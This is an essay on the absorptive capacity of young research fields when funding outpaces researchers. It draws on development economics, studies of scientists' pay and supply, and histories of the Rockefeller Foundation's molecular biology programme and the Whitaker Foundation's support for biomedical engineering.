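# Absorptive capacity when a young research field has more money than researchers

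## What absorptive capacity means and how money can outrun researchers

The absorptive capacity of a research field is the amount of money it can spend in a given period before the return on the next dollar falls below what the funder will accept. The idea matters most for young fields, because a donor or government can multiply a budget within a year, while a new researcher takes several years to train. When money arrives faster than capable people, it tends to go into higher pay for existing researchers, fund weaker projects, or remain unspent. Funders met this problem in molecular biology in the 1930s, in biomedical engineering from the 1970s and in HIV research in the 1980s. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, met it around 2000. Since 2015 it has come up in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent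 serious harm from advanced AI systems.

A field's absorptive capacity in this sense depends on when it is measured and on how good the funder needs the results to be. A field that can use $10 million well this year may be able to use $50 million five years from now, and a funder who accepts modest results will find more to pay for than one who insists on excellent ones.

### Development aid, firms and charities

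The term "absorptive capacity" comes from the economics of development aid. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, who reviewed its history in *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (2007), found an early acknowledgement of limits on how much aid a country can absorb in the World Bank's annual report for 1949. In 1957 the economists Millikan and Rostow proposed giving each poor country as much aid as it had the capacity to use, and in 1961 Rosenstein-Rodan used the same idea to estimate how much capital developing countries needed. People then used the idea to argue for more aid, but half a century later, when large increases in aid were expected, they mostly used it to warn against waste. By then it also had four meanings: slow disbursement of money already promised, macroeconomic harm such as an overvalued currency, a falling marginal return, and damage to the recipient's institutions. The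 falling marginal return, where each extra dollar or grant adds less than the one before, applies most directly to research.

Adler's *Absorptive Capacity* (1965), a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the clearest account of the concept. Adler imagines ranking all the investments a country could make by expected return. Absorptive capacity is the amount the country can invest before the return drops below the lowest rate the investor will accept. Capacity is therefore higher for an investor who accepts a lower rate. Adler thought an absolute ceiling unlikely, since it would mean that beyond some sum no project with a positive return remained.

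Adler's definition holds fixed what he calls "co-operant factors", the other things capital needs to be productive, such as a workforce with the right skills. Where these are scarce, the first projects may earn a great deal and the next ones much less. The aim of policy is then to increase their supply so that returns decline less steeply, though Adler warns that in the short run this may be impossible, or so costly that it wipes out the return. In a research field, the co-operant factors are trained researchers, people able to supervise newcomers, laboratories, and grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants. A field-building grant is meant to increase the supply of these factors by paying for training, posts or new organisations instead of a piece of research.

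Returns can rise with spending. Adler's example is a hydroelectric plant that earns too little on its own but becomes worthwhile once somebody also builds an aluminium works to use the power. The same is true of an expensive instrument and the team needed to run it. This is one reason to prefer Adler's threshold to the definition in *Aid absorption*, a review on the British government's website, which places the limit where returns start to diminish. That can happen long before the next project stops being worth its cost.

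In business studies, the phrase has a different meaning. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. In one of their examples, students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Their concept is about learning, not funding, so a firm could have high absorptive capacity in their sense and still have no use for more money.

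Charity evaluators use a more closely related concept, "room for more funding", which is the additional money one organisation could use well now. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, introduced the question of what an additional donation would change, as distinct from whether a charity's past work was good. It argued that Smile Train, a charity that pays for surgery, was short of skilled surgeons rather than funds for its main programme. GiveWell (2021) later applied the term to its grantmaking as a whole. In its hypothetical example, a year's search finds two malaria programmes that can each use $5 million at eight times the value of giving cash to poor people, and a cash-transfer programme that can use $20 million. If the minimum for funding is eight times the value of cash, room for more funding is $10 million. If the minimum is the value of cash, it is $30 million, even though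 the programmes are the same. *Room for more funding*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites an argument by Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt that returns usually decline smoothly rather than in steps like these, so a curve of impact against funding is clearer than talk of a "gap" to fill.

### How extra spending turns into pay

Suppose that a field spends its whole budget on pay. Spending E is then the number of researchers L multiplied by their average pay w:

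E = L × w

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from this identity because it is easy to overlook. A government can raise E without raising L, since the entire increase can go into w.

The split depends on the supply elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by one per cent. If e is constant, L is proportional to w^e, and E is therefore proportional to w^(1+e). Turning this round gives the growth of each part:

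L grows with E^(e/(1+e)), and w grows with E^(1/(1+e))

For a doubled budget the results are these:

| Supply elasticity e | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% |

At low elasticities, each added researcher is very expensive, because everyone in the field gets the higher pay, not only the recruits. In a field of 100 researchers who are each paid one unit, another 100 units of money add about 12 researchers if e is 0.2, at roughly eight old salaries each. If e is 4, the same money adds 74, at about 1.35 old salaries each.

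The formula is a simplification. Part of any research budget goes on equipment and materials, which a funder can often buy in larger amounts without driving up the price. But pay is by far the largest item, at 79 per cent of the cost of research and development in American business, according to *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026). The elasticity also depends on time. Few people can become physicists within a year of a pay rise, but more can within ten if the field has enough experienced people to supervise them, so the speed of a funding increase matters as well as its size. Freeman and Salzman ask what a "shortage" of engineers can mean when pay is free to rise until supply meets demand. They cite Arrow and Capron, who in 1959 attributed shortages to rapid shifts in demand, like the sudden American need for engineers and physicists during the space race.

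### Goolsbee's estimate

The best-known test of whether public money ends up in scientists' pay is Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Goolsbee compared the wages of scientific personnel in the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey, with changes in federal research spending. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

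During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income. Romer reports estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Pay also rose for electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers, whose work had much to do with defence, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. This pattern supports the view that the spending caused the increases.

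Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count every extra dollar as extra research when some of the money only raises pay for research that would have happened anyway. If an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two thirds of the published one. Employers outside the programme also faced higher costs. A computer manufacturer with no federal contract still had to pay its electrical engineers more, so it could afford less research.

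These effects are short-run and strongest in defence, and they are inferred from wages rather than from a count of researchers or discoveries. Even if pay takes a substantial share of each new dollar, the rest can still earn a good return. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified all the significant postwar changes in research appropriations at five large federal agencies and found that increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity.

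### Romer's case for subsidising supply

Romer argued that if the number of scientists barely responds to pay, a government that wants more research should try to produce more scientists. He wrote that American policy had instead spent twenty years subsidising firms' demand for scientists through a tax credit and research grants. If the total number of scientists is fixed, a subsidised firm can hire more only by taking them from other employers, so firms end up bidding against one another for the same staff.

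Romer gave several reasons for thinking that supply was slow to respond. One was that students did not know what scientists earned. His research assistant began applications to sixty leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none sent figures on the distribution of its graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in the first packet. Universities also had little reason to expand science teaching at the expense of other departments, and they graded science courses more harshly. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in a sample of mathematics courses received an A or a B, against 85 per cent in comparable English courses. Foreign students responded far more strongly than Americans when places opened up. Between 1986 and 1995, annual science and engineering doctorates awarded to US citizens rose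 from about 8,000 to 10,000, while those awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

Romer considers three defences of demand subsidies. The first is that the money also buys equipment. He answers that subsidising equipment directly would be much cheaper, since it made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending. The second is that officials will move scientists to better projects, but even strong supporters of the programmes hesitated to claim that. The third is that higher pay will eventually draw in more scientists. Romer considers this the serious defence, and asks whether there are cheaper ways to get the same scientists.

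He proposed three measures. Universities would receive training grants of about $1 billion a year in total, or roughly $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree. Promising students would receive fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study at any programme they chose. National examinations would test what science students had learned. The examinations were partly meant to guard against relabelling, the practice of describing existing work in a new field's terms to qualify for its money. A university paid for each science degree might rename degrees it already awarded or reduce their content.

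The weakness of a supply subsidy is that the people it trains may not find permanent jobs, as Romer's own figures show. In the early 1980s, American universities employed about 17,000 people who had finished a science or engineering doctorate within the previous three years, around half of them in faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but the number in faculty jobs was still about 8,500. The whole increase had gone into postdoctoral and other temporary positions. Romer's solution was to train more of them for research in industry. A young field often has no industry to hire them, so a funder who pays for training may also have to pay for the jobs.

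### Why a small field is different

Romer and Goolsbee were writing about science on a national scale. Romer calculated that raising American research spending by one per cent of national income, then about $100 billion, would require some 500,000 more research workers, and asked where they would come from. A field of 200 people needs only 200 more to double, and it can recruit them from many thousands of scientists in neighbouring subjects. It should not have to raise pay much to attract them. The supply of researchers to one field is therefore more elastic than the supply to science as a whole, because a single field can grow by drawing people from other fields.

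Lehr makes the same distinction between a single firm and the whole market for inventors, and measures how pay changes when a single firm hires more of them. He followed 810 American listed companies between 1975 and 2019, using jumps in their share prices to identify times when a company wanted more inventors for reasons unrelated to its appeal as an employer. On average, a company that expanded its inventor workforce by 10 per cent had to raise their pay by 3.8 per cent. The figure was 6.7 per cent for companies with above-median numbers of inventors and close to zero for smaller ones. In the formula above, 6.7 per cent corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.5, so a doubled budget would bring a large company about 50 per cent more inventors, while a small one could nearly double its number.

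However, changing fields means doing a different kind of work, which changing employers usually does not. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) studied movement between 132 patenting fields from 1970 to 2019. When the average market value of a field's patents rose by 1 per cent, the supply of inventors' work to that field rose by only 0.14 per cent. The response was weaker after 1995 (0.07) than before (0.17), and even over ten-year periods it was between about 0.12 and 0.3. The paper suggests that growing specialisation has made it harder to switch. It measures reward by the patent's value to the company, not the inventor's pay, so these numbers need adjusting before they are used in the formula. They also range from 0.016 in one field to 2.27 in electronic circuitry. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a small field can recruit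 easily just because it is small.

The two sets of findings are consistent if we distinguish headcount from skill. A small field that offers decent pay can usually fill its posts, but it cannot quickly find people who already know its problems and methods, because almost nobody outside the field does. Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge implies that recruits from a closely related subject will become useful sooner than recruits from a distant one, though all of them will need time to learn the new field. So when money arrives too fast in a small field, the damage is more likely to appear as quality dilution, a fall in the average quality of people or projects as the field expands, than as higher pay.

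### Average and marginal return

Quality dilution does not prove that a funder has spent too much. Suppose a funder makes 50 grants, each worth 10 units of research value. It then makes 50 more, which cost the same but are worth only 6 units each. The average falls from 10 to 8, but the total rises from 500 to 800. The field has produced 300 units that it would not have produced otherwise.

Whether the funder should have made the second 50 grants depends on what else the money could have done. Making them was right if the next best use was worth 5 units per grant, but wrong if it was worth 7. In the second case, the average of 8 would have hidden the mistake because it is higher than 7. Similarly, Pablo notes that where returns diminish, a forecast based on an organisation's past average will overstate what further money can achieve.

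Expansion can also affect existing work. Suppose the researchers behind the first 50 grants now spend part of their time supervising newcomers and reading more applications, and the value of each of their own projects drops from 10 to 8. The total is then 400 plus 300, or 700. The new grants still appear to be worth 6 each, but the expansion has added only 200 units, or 4 per new grant. An evaluator who examined the new projects one by one would miss this loss. Newcomers can also improve the older projects by bringing new methods or ideas. Both effects are very hard to measure in practice.

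### What a funder can do

A funder with more money than its field can readily use has six main options, which it can combine:

- It can raise pay, which helps to keep good people and attracts some new ones, but costs more for work already under way.
- It can train newcomers, for example through fellowships (paid, fixed-term training places, usually under a named supervisor), and accept that the results will take years.
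- It can recruit from other fields, which is usually quicker than training from scratch but requires people to give up some of the expertise they have.
- It can buy equipment, data or computing power, if the researchers it already has could do more with them.
- It can hire grantmakers, if good projects exist and nobody has the time to find and assess them.
- It can wait, and lose whatever the research would have achieved in the meantime.

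GiveWell tried the last two together. In 2021 it judged that its biggest obstacle was a lack of research staff to identify good opportunities, rather than a lack of opportunities. It had grown from 17 researchers in 2019 to 22 and wanted more. Meanwhile, it decided to hold back $110 million of the $500 million or more it expected to raise that year. Beasley (2021) reported criticism of the decision in *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*. By July 2022, GiveWell (2022) no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it was finding. The delay turned out to be short, and GiveWell was adding staff to look for grants while it waited.

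## Molecular biology: the Rockefeller Foundation programme from 1933

In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the largest private patrons of science in the United States, began paying physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, first called its subject "vital processes", then "experimental biology", and from 1938 "molecular biology", a term he coined. The programme ended in 1951. Donors still hold it up as a model, and the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the Foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly". But the programme began in the depths of the Depression, so researchers may not have been scarcer than money.

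### From buildings to chosen researchers

For most of its early life, the Foundation avoided choosing which scientists to fund. Kohler (1976), in *The Management of Science*, reports that the Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all on buildings and endowments and most at a few major universities. One of the charities, the International Education Board, granted $16 million for natural science between 1923 and 1929, of which 1.6 per cent went directly to research. The officers described this approach as making the peaks higher, meaning that they would help the strongest universities and let competition improve the rest.

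The policy also protected the Foundation from the charge that it was using private wealth to dictate what scientists studied. Universities decided how to use the capital, and the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, chose who received fellowships.

By the mid-1920s, universities had grown so much that the Foundation could no longer influence the whole of academic science by paying for buildings. Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, reorganised the charities into a single foundation in 1928 and gave it the task of advancing knowledge through research. Between 1929 and 1932, the Foundation spent $11.9 million on the natural sciences, but 67 per cent of that still went to capital. Another $1.86 million went to National Research Council fellowships. Most of the $1.63 million for research went to universities to distribute as they liked. Grants to individual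 researchers, mainly Europeans, came to only $368,000, about 3 per cent of the $11.9 million.

Weaver took over the natural sciences division in 1932. He was a mathematician and physicist from the University of Wisconsin with no training in biology, but he believed the future of the physical sciences lay in their application to living things. Biologists had often heard this idea before, and Kohler thinks it mattered less than the fact that Weaver was an outsider, because Weaver thought about large problems rather than the needs of established disciplines.

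Weaver's first plan was much broader than molecular biology and included the physics of the earth and atmosphere, psychology, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Max Mason, the Foundation's president, removed nearly everything except vital processes, and the trustees ended the small remaining programme in earth science in 1934. The concentration that later admirers praised therefore resulted partly from having too little money for the original plan.

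### Were people scarcer than money?

The Foundation was short of money by its own standards. The yield on its securities fell from 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 to 4.21 per cent in 1933, and the Foundation could not sell them without heavy losses. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933), it began that year with $55.7 million in hand but had already promised $52.8 million, which left $2.9 million for new grants. During the year it received $8.3 million and paid out $14.8 million, much of it on old commitments.

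The Rockefeller Foundation's payments for university land and buildings fell from $1.14 million in 1933 to $150,000 in 1935, according to its *Annual Report 1935* (1935). Its payments for university research programmes, across all divisions, stayed at about $2.2 million.

Scientists had even less money than their patron. Some people blamed physical science for the Depression and called for a moratorium on research. Kohler writes that some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology to restore their prestige and keep their research going. Money therefore probably drew researchers into Weaver's field more easily than it would have in a boom. A chemist with no other source of research money might change subject for a few thousand dollars a year.

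Suitable people were nevertheless very rare. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's later history of the programme, physics, chemistry and biology were almost entirely separate in universities, and the few researchers who worked across them had no group to connect them. Weaver needed biologists who could use physical methods, or physicists and chemists willing to study living matter, but universities trained hardly any of either.

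Weaver was particularly worried about the shortage of organic chemists. He wrote in 1936 that the weakness of American work on the structure of natural substances was limiting his whole programme, and that the country had fewer than five leading organic chemists. Europe had many more, so the British chemist Robert Robinson became important to Weaver's plans.

The shortage of biophysicists had a different cause. In 1938 Weaver noted that able young physicists were interested in biology but hesitated to enter a field that offered little chance of a permanent job. Building up biophysics would have required professorships, laboratories and systematic training, which the Foundation was unwilling to fund. More money could have eased this shortage, though slowly. Romer found the same difficulty among American postdoctoral researchers sixty years later.

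The early programme had a modest budget, which its officers kept roughly in proportion to the small number of suitable people, so it did not have more money than it could use. They did discuss whether a bigger effort would work. In 1934 Fosdick led an appraisal of the Foundation's programmes and asked David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, for an opinion. Edsall expected important results over several decades but saw no reliable evidence that large spending would produce them quickly. He favoured backing promising projects, even expensive or risky ones, but not a comprehensive plan that relied on money alone. The appraisal ruled out larger budgets and large projects for the time being, mainly to save money. Edsall's argument, however, was about absorptive capacity and would have applied to a richer foundation too.

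### What the programme paid for

Weaver mainly used project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Each grant supported one researcher, or a small group often from different disciplines, to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. Universities provided the buildings and paid the overheads.

Weaver had first hoped to rely on grants to institutions, with smaller sums for individuals, but the financial crisis forced him to suspend both. He had seen project grants as a compromise, but they suited him better because they were small enough not to alarm the trustees and they let him choose each piece of work.

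By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in hormones and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. Thirty-one were in the United States. If all 39 cost the typical amount, the total was about $260,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the division had spent annually between 1929 and 1932.

Many of the projects depended on new instruments or materials. Harold Urey worked with biologists and biochemists at Columbia University on heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen that researchers can follow through the body. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes for similar purposes in Copenhagen. The Foundation gave the Swedish chemist The Svedberg money to develop the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins solutions fast enough to separate proteins, and later paid for several of the first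 ultracentrifuges in the United States.

The Foundation also trained people. It cut the general fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine, but developed new ones in vital processes. It gave some former fellows between $100 and $1,000 for research in their first posts, although so many small grants were hard to administer.

Some of the Foundation's support went to a community that already existed. Plant breeders at Cornell University ran a cooperative for maize geneticists and asked members to send in new genes, data and short accounts of their problems. In September 1934 the Maize Genetics Cooperation (1934) told members that the Foundation would support the work for five years. Researchers could then share results before publication, at little cost and without anyone changing fields.

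Spending rose again as the economy recovered. From late 1936 Weaver encouraged his staff to look for larger grants to make, including one to the chemistry departments at Oxford. The Foundation's natural sciences total for 1938 was $2.95 million, according to a summary reproduced on the blog page *1938 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013). The war reversed the increase. In 1943 the division received only about $599,000 of the $7.76 million the Foundation appropriated, according to its *Annual Report 1943* (1943). One year's appropriations could cover several years of work, so these sums show the direction of the budget better than the amount of research under way.

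### How Weaver found and moved scientists

In the programme's first three years, Weaver and three full-time officers made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries, or roughly one visit every two days. Weaver kept a diary of his tours, including a trip to Europe from 3 May to 13 June 1933. The officers filled notebooks with what they learned, which helped them see who was making progress and who might work well together.

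The Foundation's staff used contacts from a decade of fellowships and grants in physics and chemistry, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's records. They looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines, then tried to persuade each one that the best opportunities were in biology.

At first Weaver relied on committees of outside scientists to judge applications. As he gained confidence, he sought out applicants and chose projects himself, and wanted any new committees only to advise. Few of the people he chose in biochemistry were biochemists in the usual sense. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians or biologists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were notably absent. Weaver thought people from outside biochemistry were doing the most promising work in it.

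Weaver also considered what further money would add. In Kohler's account, the Foundation's ideal field had already had some success but still had much to discover. Fields were unattractive if they needed heavy investment before they produced anything, or if they already had so much support that more would bring diminishing returns. Government and drug companies already funded nutrition research, so within that field Weaver supported only the biochemistry of vitamins. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics were suitable because they had good laboratories and a supply of recruits, and researchers had barely applied physical methods to parts of them.

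Grants often led to further grants. The Foundation supported George Beadle's early work with Boris Ephrussi on the genetics of eye colour, and then his work with Edward Tatum in the early 1940s on how genes control chemical processes in cells. An officer who had followed a scientist for several years could judge a new proposal by the results of the previous grant.

This way of choosing people had serious critics inside the Foundation. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, chaired a group of experts for the 1934 appraisal. He feared that scientists would change subject to get grants rather than because the work interested them. He thought some projects were designed more to fit the Foundation's scheme than around what was feasible. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should direct research in biology. Fosdick also warned that when a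 foundation announces an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal" for it. Both men were describing a risk that applicants would relabel their work to win grants, and Fosdick wanted officers to select more strictly. Repeated visits gave officers some protection, since it is harder to rename old work for somebody who has seen the laboratory. But nobody provided a comparable check on Weaver's own enthusiasms.

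### Linus Pauling at Caltech

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had made his name by working out the structure of minerals and other crystals. Mason had given him a Foundation grant for this work around 1930, before Weaver arrived, and Pauling's *Report on Research* covers a further year of Rockefeller funding from July 1932. When funding for crystal research ran short in the Depression, Pauling turned to biology, and the Foundation paid for most of the new work, according to *New website details Linus Pauling's breakthroughs in protein structure* (2013).

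In a letter to the Rockefeller Foundation dated 22 November 1934, Pauling asked for $10,000 a year for three years to study haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and chlorophyll, which captures light in plants. Weaver wrote in a letter to Pauling (1934) the next day that he expected to offer $10,000 for one year only, for problems of biological importance. Pauling (1934) replied that haemoglobin was so difficult that one year would not be a real test of his methods, but he was confident that in three years he would learn a good deal about its structure and how it takes up oxygen.

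Weaver (1934) confirmed on 27 December that the Foundation would pay Pauling up to $10,000 a year for three years from July 1935, and that Caltech would add $5,000. Weaver hoped this would make it easier for Pauling to keep staff and plan ahead. Caltech's contribution also helped steer the research, because it let Pauling spend more of the Foundation's money on biological substances. A month later, Pauling (1935) had started on haemoglobin, but despite the secure grant he was losing time because he could not get pure samples.

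Linus Pauling delivered much of what he had promised. In 1936 he and Charles Coryell showed that haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it binds oxygen, which gave evidence about the chemical bonds involved. Working out the structure of proteins took far longer.

In August 1944 Pauling wrote from Caltech (1944) with a proposal to speed up research on molecular structure. His colleague Robert Corey, working with one assistant, had taken one to two years to find the crystal structure of one amino acid, a building block of proteins. Pauling thought that one trained assistant could do the same job in about a year with punched-card machines for the calculations. He wanted roughly twenty assistants under four senior scientists for three years, at a cost of nearly $160,000, to do work that would otherwise take twenty years. He expected many young scientists to be looking for jobs when the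 war ended.

Weaver doubted this. In his 1944 reply for the Rockefeller Foundation, he predicted that universities would fill with students and compete for young teachers, making able, well-trained researchers hard to find. He thought the problem was of the first importance, but he asked Pauling how effective programmes of different sizes would be, which was in effect a question about the marginal return.

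Pauling accepted that there might be no surplus of scientists. He believed fifteen or twenty of the fifty people on his wartime project were suitable, though not all would want to stay. If recruiting proved difficult, the work could take six years instead of three. He even thought a slower programme might use the money somewhat better, but he preferred the faster one because he feared he might otherwise not live to see the answers. Seven years later he, Corey and Herman Branson described the alpha helix, a coiled structure found in many proteins.

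Pauling's case is good evidence that a grant can change what an excellent scientist works on. He might have moved into biology without it, though, since he told Weaver in 1934 that he was anxious to apply his ideas there. The money at least allowed him to do so during the Depression and to keep at it for years.

### What the grants achieved

In a 1936 assessment of the programme, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research in the chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. He thought the main success was a smaller number of projects that would not have existed otherwise, though their benefits were still mostly potential. He named nine scientists as the best evidence, including Pauling, Bohr, Robinson and the British X-ray crystallographer William Astbury. Another was Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician whose theory of protein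 structure later proved wrong.

If Weaver was right, a few grants changed the direction of research while many others paid for more of what laboratories were already doing, so average and marginal returns differed widely. The other grants could still be worth making, especially when universities had so little money. Kohler's history contains no sign that quality fell as the programme grew. By the late 1930s the programme had helped to produce a new generation of biochemists who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge and also understood physiology, so the shortage of people with both kinds of training had begun to ease.

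The best-known evidence for the programme's success is a count of Nobel laureates. According to Weaver, 18 people won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and 15 of them had received Foundation support. The support came impressively early, on average about 19 years before the prize.

The count of funded laureates cannot show how much the grants contributed to the prizewinning work, because the Foundation supported so many good laboratories that it was bound to have supported many future winners. If it funded four out of five leading scientists in the relevant subjects, about 14 of the 18 laureates would have had its money even if the grants had made no difference to anyone's work. The count also leaves out grantees who never won a prize, and it depends on someone deciding afterwards which prizes belonged to molecular biology.

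Weaver often chose people whose ability was already obvious. Bohr, Krogh and Svedberg had won Nobel Prizes before he joined the Foundation, and Pauling, who won his in 1954, had received Rockefeller money before the programme existed. Such people would probably have done important work in some field without his support. A fairer test would compare the scientists he funded with similar ones he visited and turned down. His staff saw 312 laboratories in three years and had chosen only 39 projects by the end of 1934, so the Foundation's archives may well contain enough names for this comparison.

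By the early 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a much larger scale. Weaver himself argued that the Foundation should stop funding the field and turn to agriculture. The timing was sensible because an extra dollar from the Foundation now added much less than it had in 1935.

### The historians' dispute

In a 1982 reappraisal in *Social Studies of Science*, the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the programme had favoured the transfer of techniques from physics and chemistry, and that it had influenced molecular biology less than its admirers claimed. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller* (García Deister, 2011) summarises her as arguing that the Foundation accelerated the spread of molecular approaches through the life sciences but did not directly produce the molecular biology of the 1960s. García Deister extends the argument to the operon model, François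 Jacob and Jacques Monod's explanation of how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off.

The journal published several replies in 1984. John Fuerst examined the definitions of "molecular biology" and "policy" on which the verdict depended. Robert Olby returned to Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Edward Yoxen questioned whether the transfer of techniques had been so central to the programme.

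Much of this disagreement is about what counts as molecular biology. If the term means the study of large biological molecules with physical instruments, the Foundation paid for much of the early work. If it means the science of how genes store and use information, which took shape after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, the Foundation's contribution was much less direct. Abir-Am's description of the programme fits the ultracentrifuge and isotope grants well, but it fits Beadle and Tatum less well because they used bread mould genetics to establish a new idea about what genes do. Her criticism still seems a fair objection to the claim that the Foundation created the field almost alone, but it doesn't rule out that the grants were very good value.

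Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, focused more on what the Foundation wanted from biology. She argued that molecular biology became dominant because leading scientists and their sponsors worked systematically to direct research towards a shared vision of science and society. The Foundation was open about its social aims. Its report for 1933 described a concentration on human behaviour "with the aim of control through understanding". In a report to the trustees in February 1934, Weaver asked whether genetics might allow people "to breed, in the future, superior men", and whether knowledge of vital processes could make human behaviour more rational.

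Kohler's history suggests that some of this language was meant to win over trustees who wanted useful results during a social crisis. Weaver appealed to practical benefits less often after 1934, and was rather relieved when Fosdick moved hormones and sex biology to the medical division in 1937. Pauling's letters about his grants mostly discuss bonds, crystals and staff. In October 1944 he mentioned an immediate human need to understand the physical and chemical basis of bodily processes, a much more modest aim than breeding superior men. Scientists could take the money without sharing all of the sponsor's hopes, but they had to work on the sponsor's questions, and in the 1930s a biologist with other questions had few patrons. Weaver considered experimental embryology a healthy field that was not yet ready for physical methods, and was content to let it stay small.

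## Biomedical engineering: the Whitaker Foundation, 1975 to 2006

Weaver noticed in 1938 that young physicists hesitated to enter biology because it offered so few permanent jobs, but the Rockefeller Foundation would not pay for professorships. The Whitaker Foundation, which began work in 1976, paid for them. Over thirty years it gave away about $800 million, mostly to make biomedical engineering, the use of engineering in medicine and biology, an ordinary university subject with its own departments. It deliberately spent its whole endowment and then closed.

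The money came from Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who founded the electrical connector manufacturer AMP and died in 1975, and his wife Helen. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006) puts their bequest at $131 million, while Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund* gives $60 million from him and $37 million from her in 1982. Whitaker suggested that the foundation spend everything within about forty years of his death but left no instructions about what to fund. According to the Capital Research Center (1998), the board, mostly his friends and associates, chose biomedical engineering because he had been interested in both medicine and engineering.

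### A field short of posts

Biomedical engineering was small in 1976 but not new. In a foreword to a history of the Biomedical Engineering Society, Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, counted about 40 American degree programmes in 1975 and only about 50 in 1990. He thought the field had promised too much in its early years, and medical companies were not yet looking for biomedical engineers.

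Research money was also hard to get. The NIH regularly rejected proposals that involved a lot of engineering, which it considered the business of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's general funder of science. The NSF thought medical proposals belonged at the NIH, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical engineering willed into existence*. William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins University, recalled that most universities were unwilling to start programmes or could not afford them.

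Capable newcomers seem to have been easier to find than university posts. Biomedical engineering had grown out of electrical, mechanical and chemical engineering, so it could recruit from those much larger fields. Veggeberg reported in *Bioengineering Grad Students To Begin Receiving Whitaker Foundation Support* that 122 students applied for at most 30 places when the foundation introduced graduate fellowships. A fellowship could pay for training, but a graduate who wanted to stay in research then needed a university willing to hire a biomedical engineer.

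### Young professors first, then departments

In its early years the foundation spent about $14 million a year, mostly on grants of three or four years to new faculty members. Science (2006) describes how one of these grants helped Sangeeta Bhatia. Like most biomedical engineers, she became an assistant professor without a long postdoc, in her case at the University of California, San Diego. She therefore had too few results to feel comfortable applying to the NIH, and she thought her project, a cartridge of liver cells for filtering patients' blood, involved too much engineering for that agency. She used the Whitaker grant to buy her first piece of equipment and hire a graduate student. She then won grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation.

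*A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports similar accounts from other grantees. Peter Ma, who worked on materials for regrowing cartilage, said he had not been ready to compete for NIH money. Darrell Irvine, who received a grant in 2003, thought the NIH would have been very unlikely to fund his work at that stage. These are the recollections of people who did well, but they agree that the grants paid for the first results a larger funder would want to see.

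Grants of this kind can help only people who already have posts. In 1991 the foundation's governing committee decided to spend the entire endowment by 2006, so that it could also pay to create posts. G. Burtt Holmes, its chairman, wrote in the 1995 annual report that the committee wanted to expand the field, not just sustain it, and saw few other sources of money. He wrote that the foundation could not have paid for academic infrastructure at its old rate of spending. The committee also shared Whitaker's dislike of foundations that outlive their purpose.

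The foundation then made several kinds of award at once:

- Research grants to young faculty members remained the largest single programme. They cost $275 million over the last fifteen years, at 80 to 100 awards a year, or roughly $200,000 each.
- Fellowships supported about 400 graduate students in all.
- Awards of about $1 million paid for new faculty members, courses or teaching space. Miller, Brightman and colleagues (2023), in *BME 2.0*, count 110 awards of this size for hiring faculty.
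- A few universities received far larger sums for buildings, laboratories and groups of new professors.

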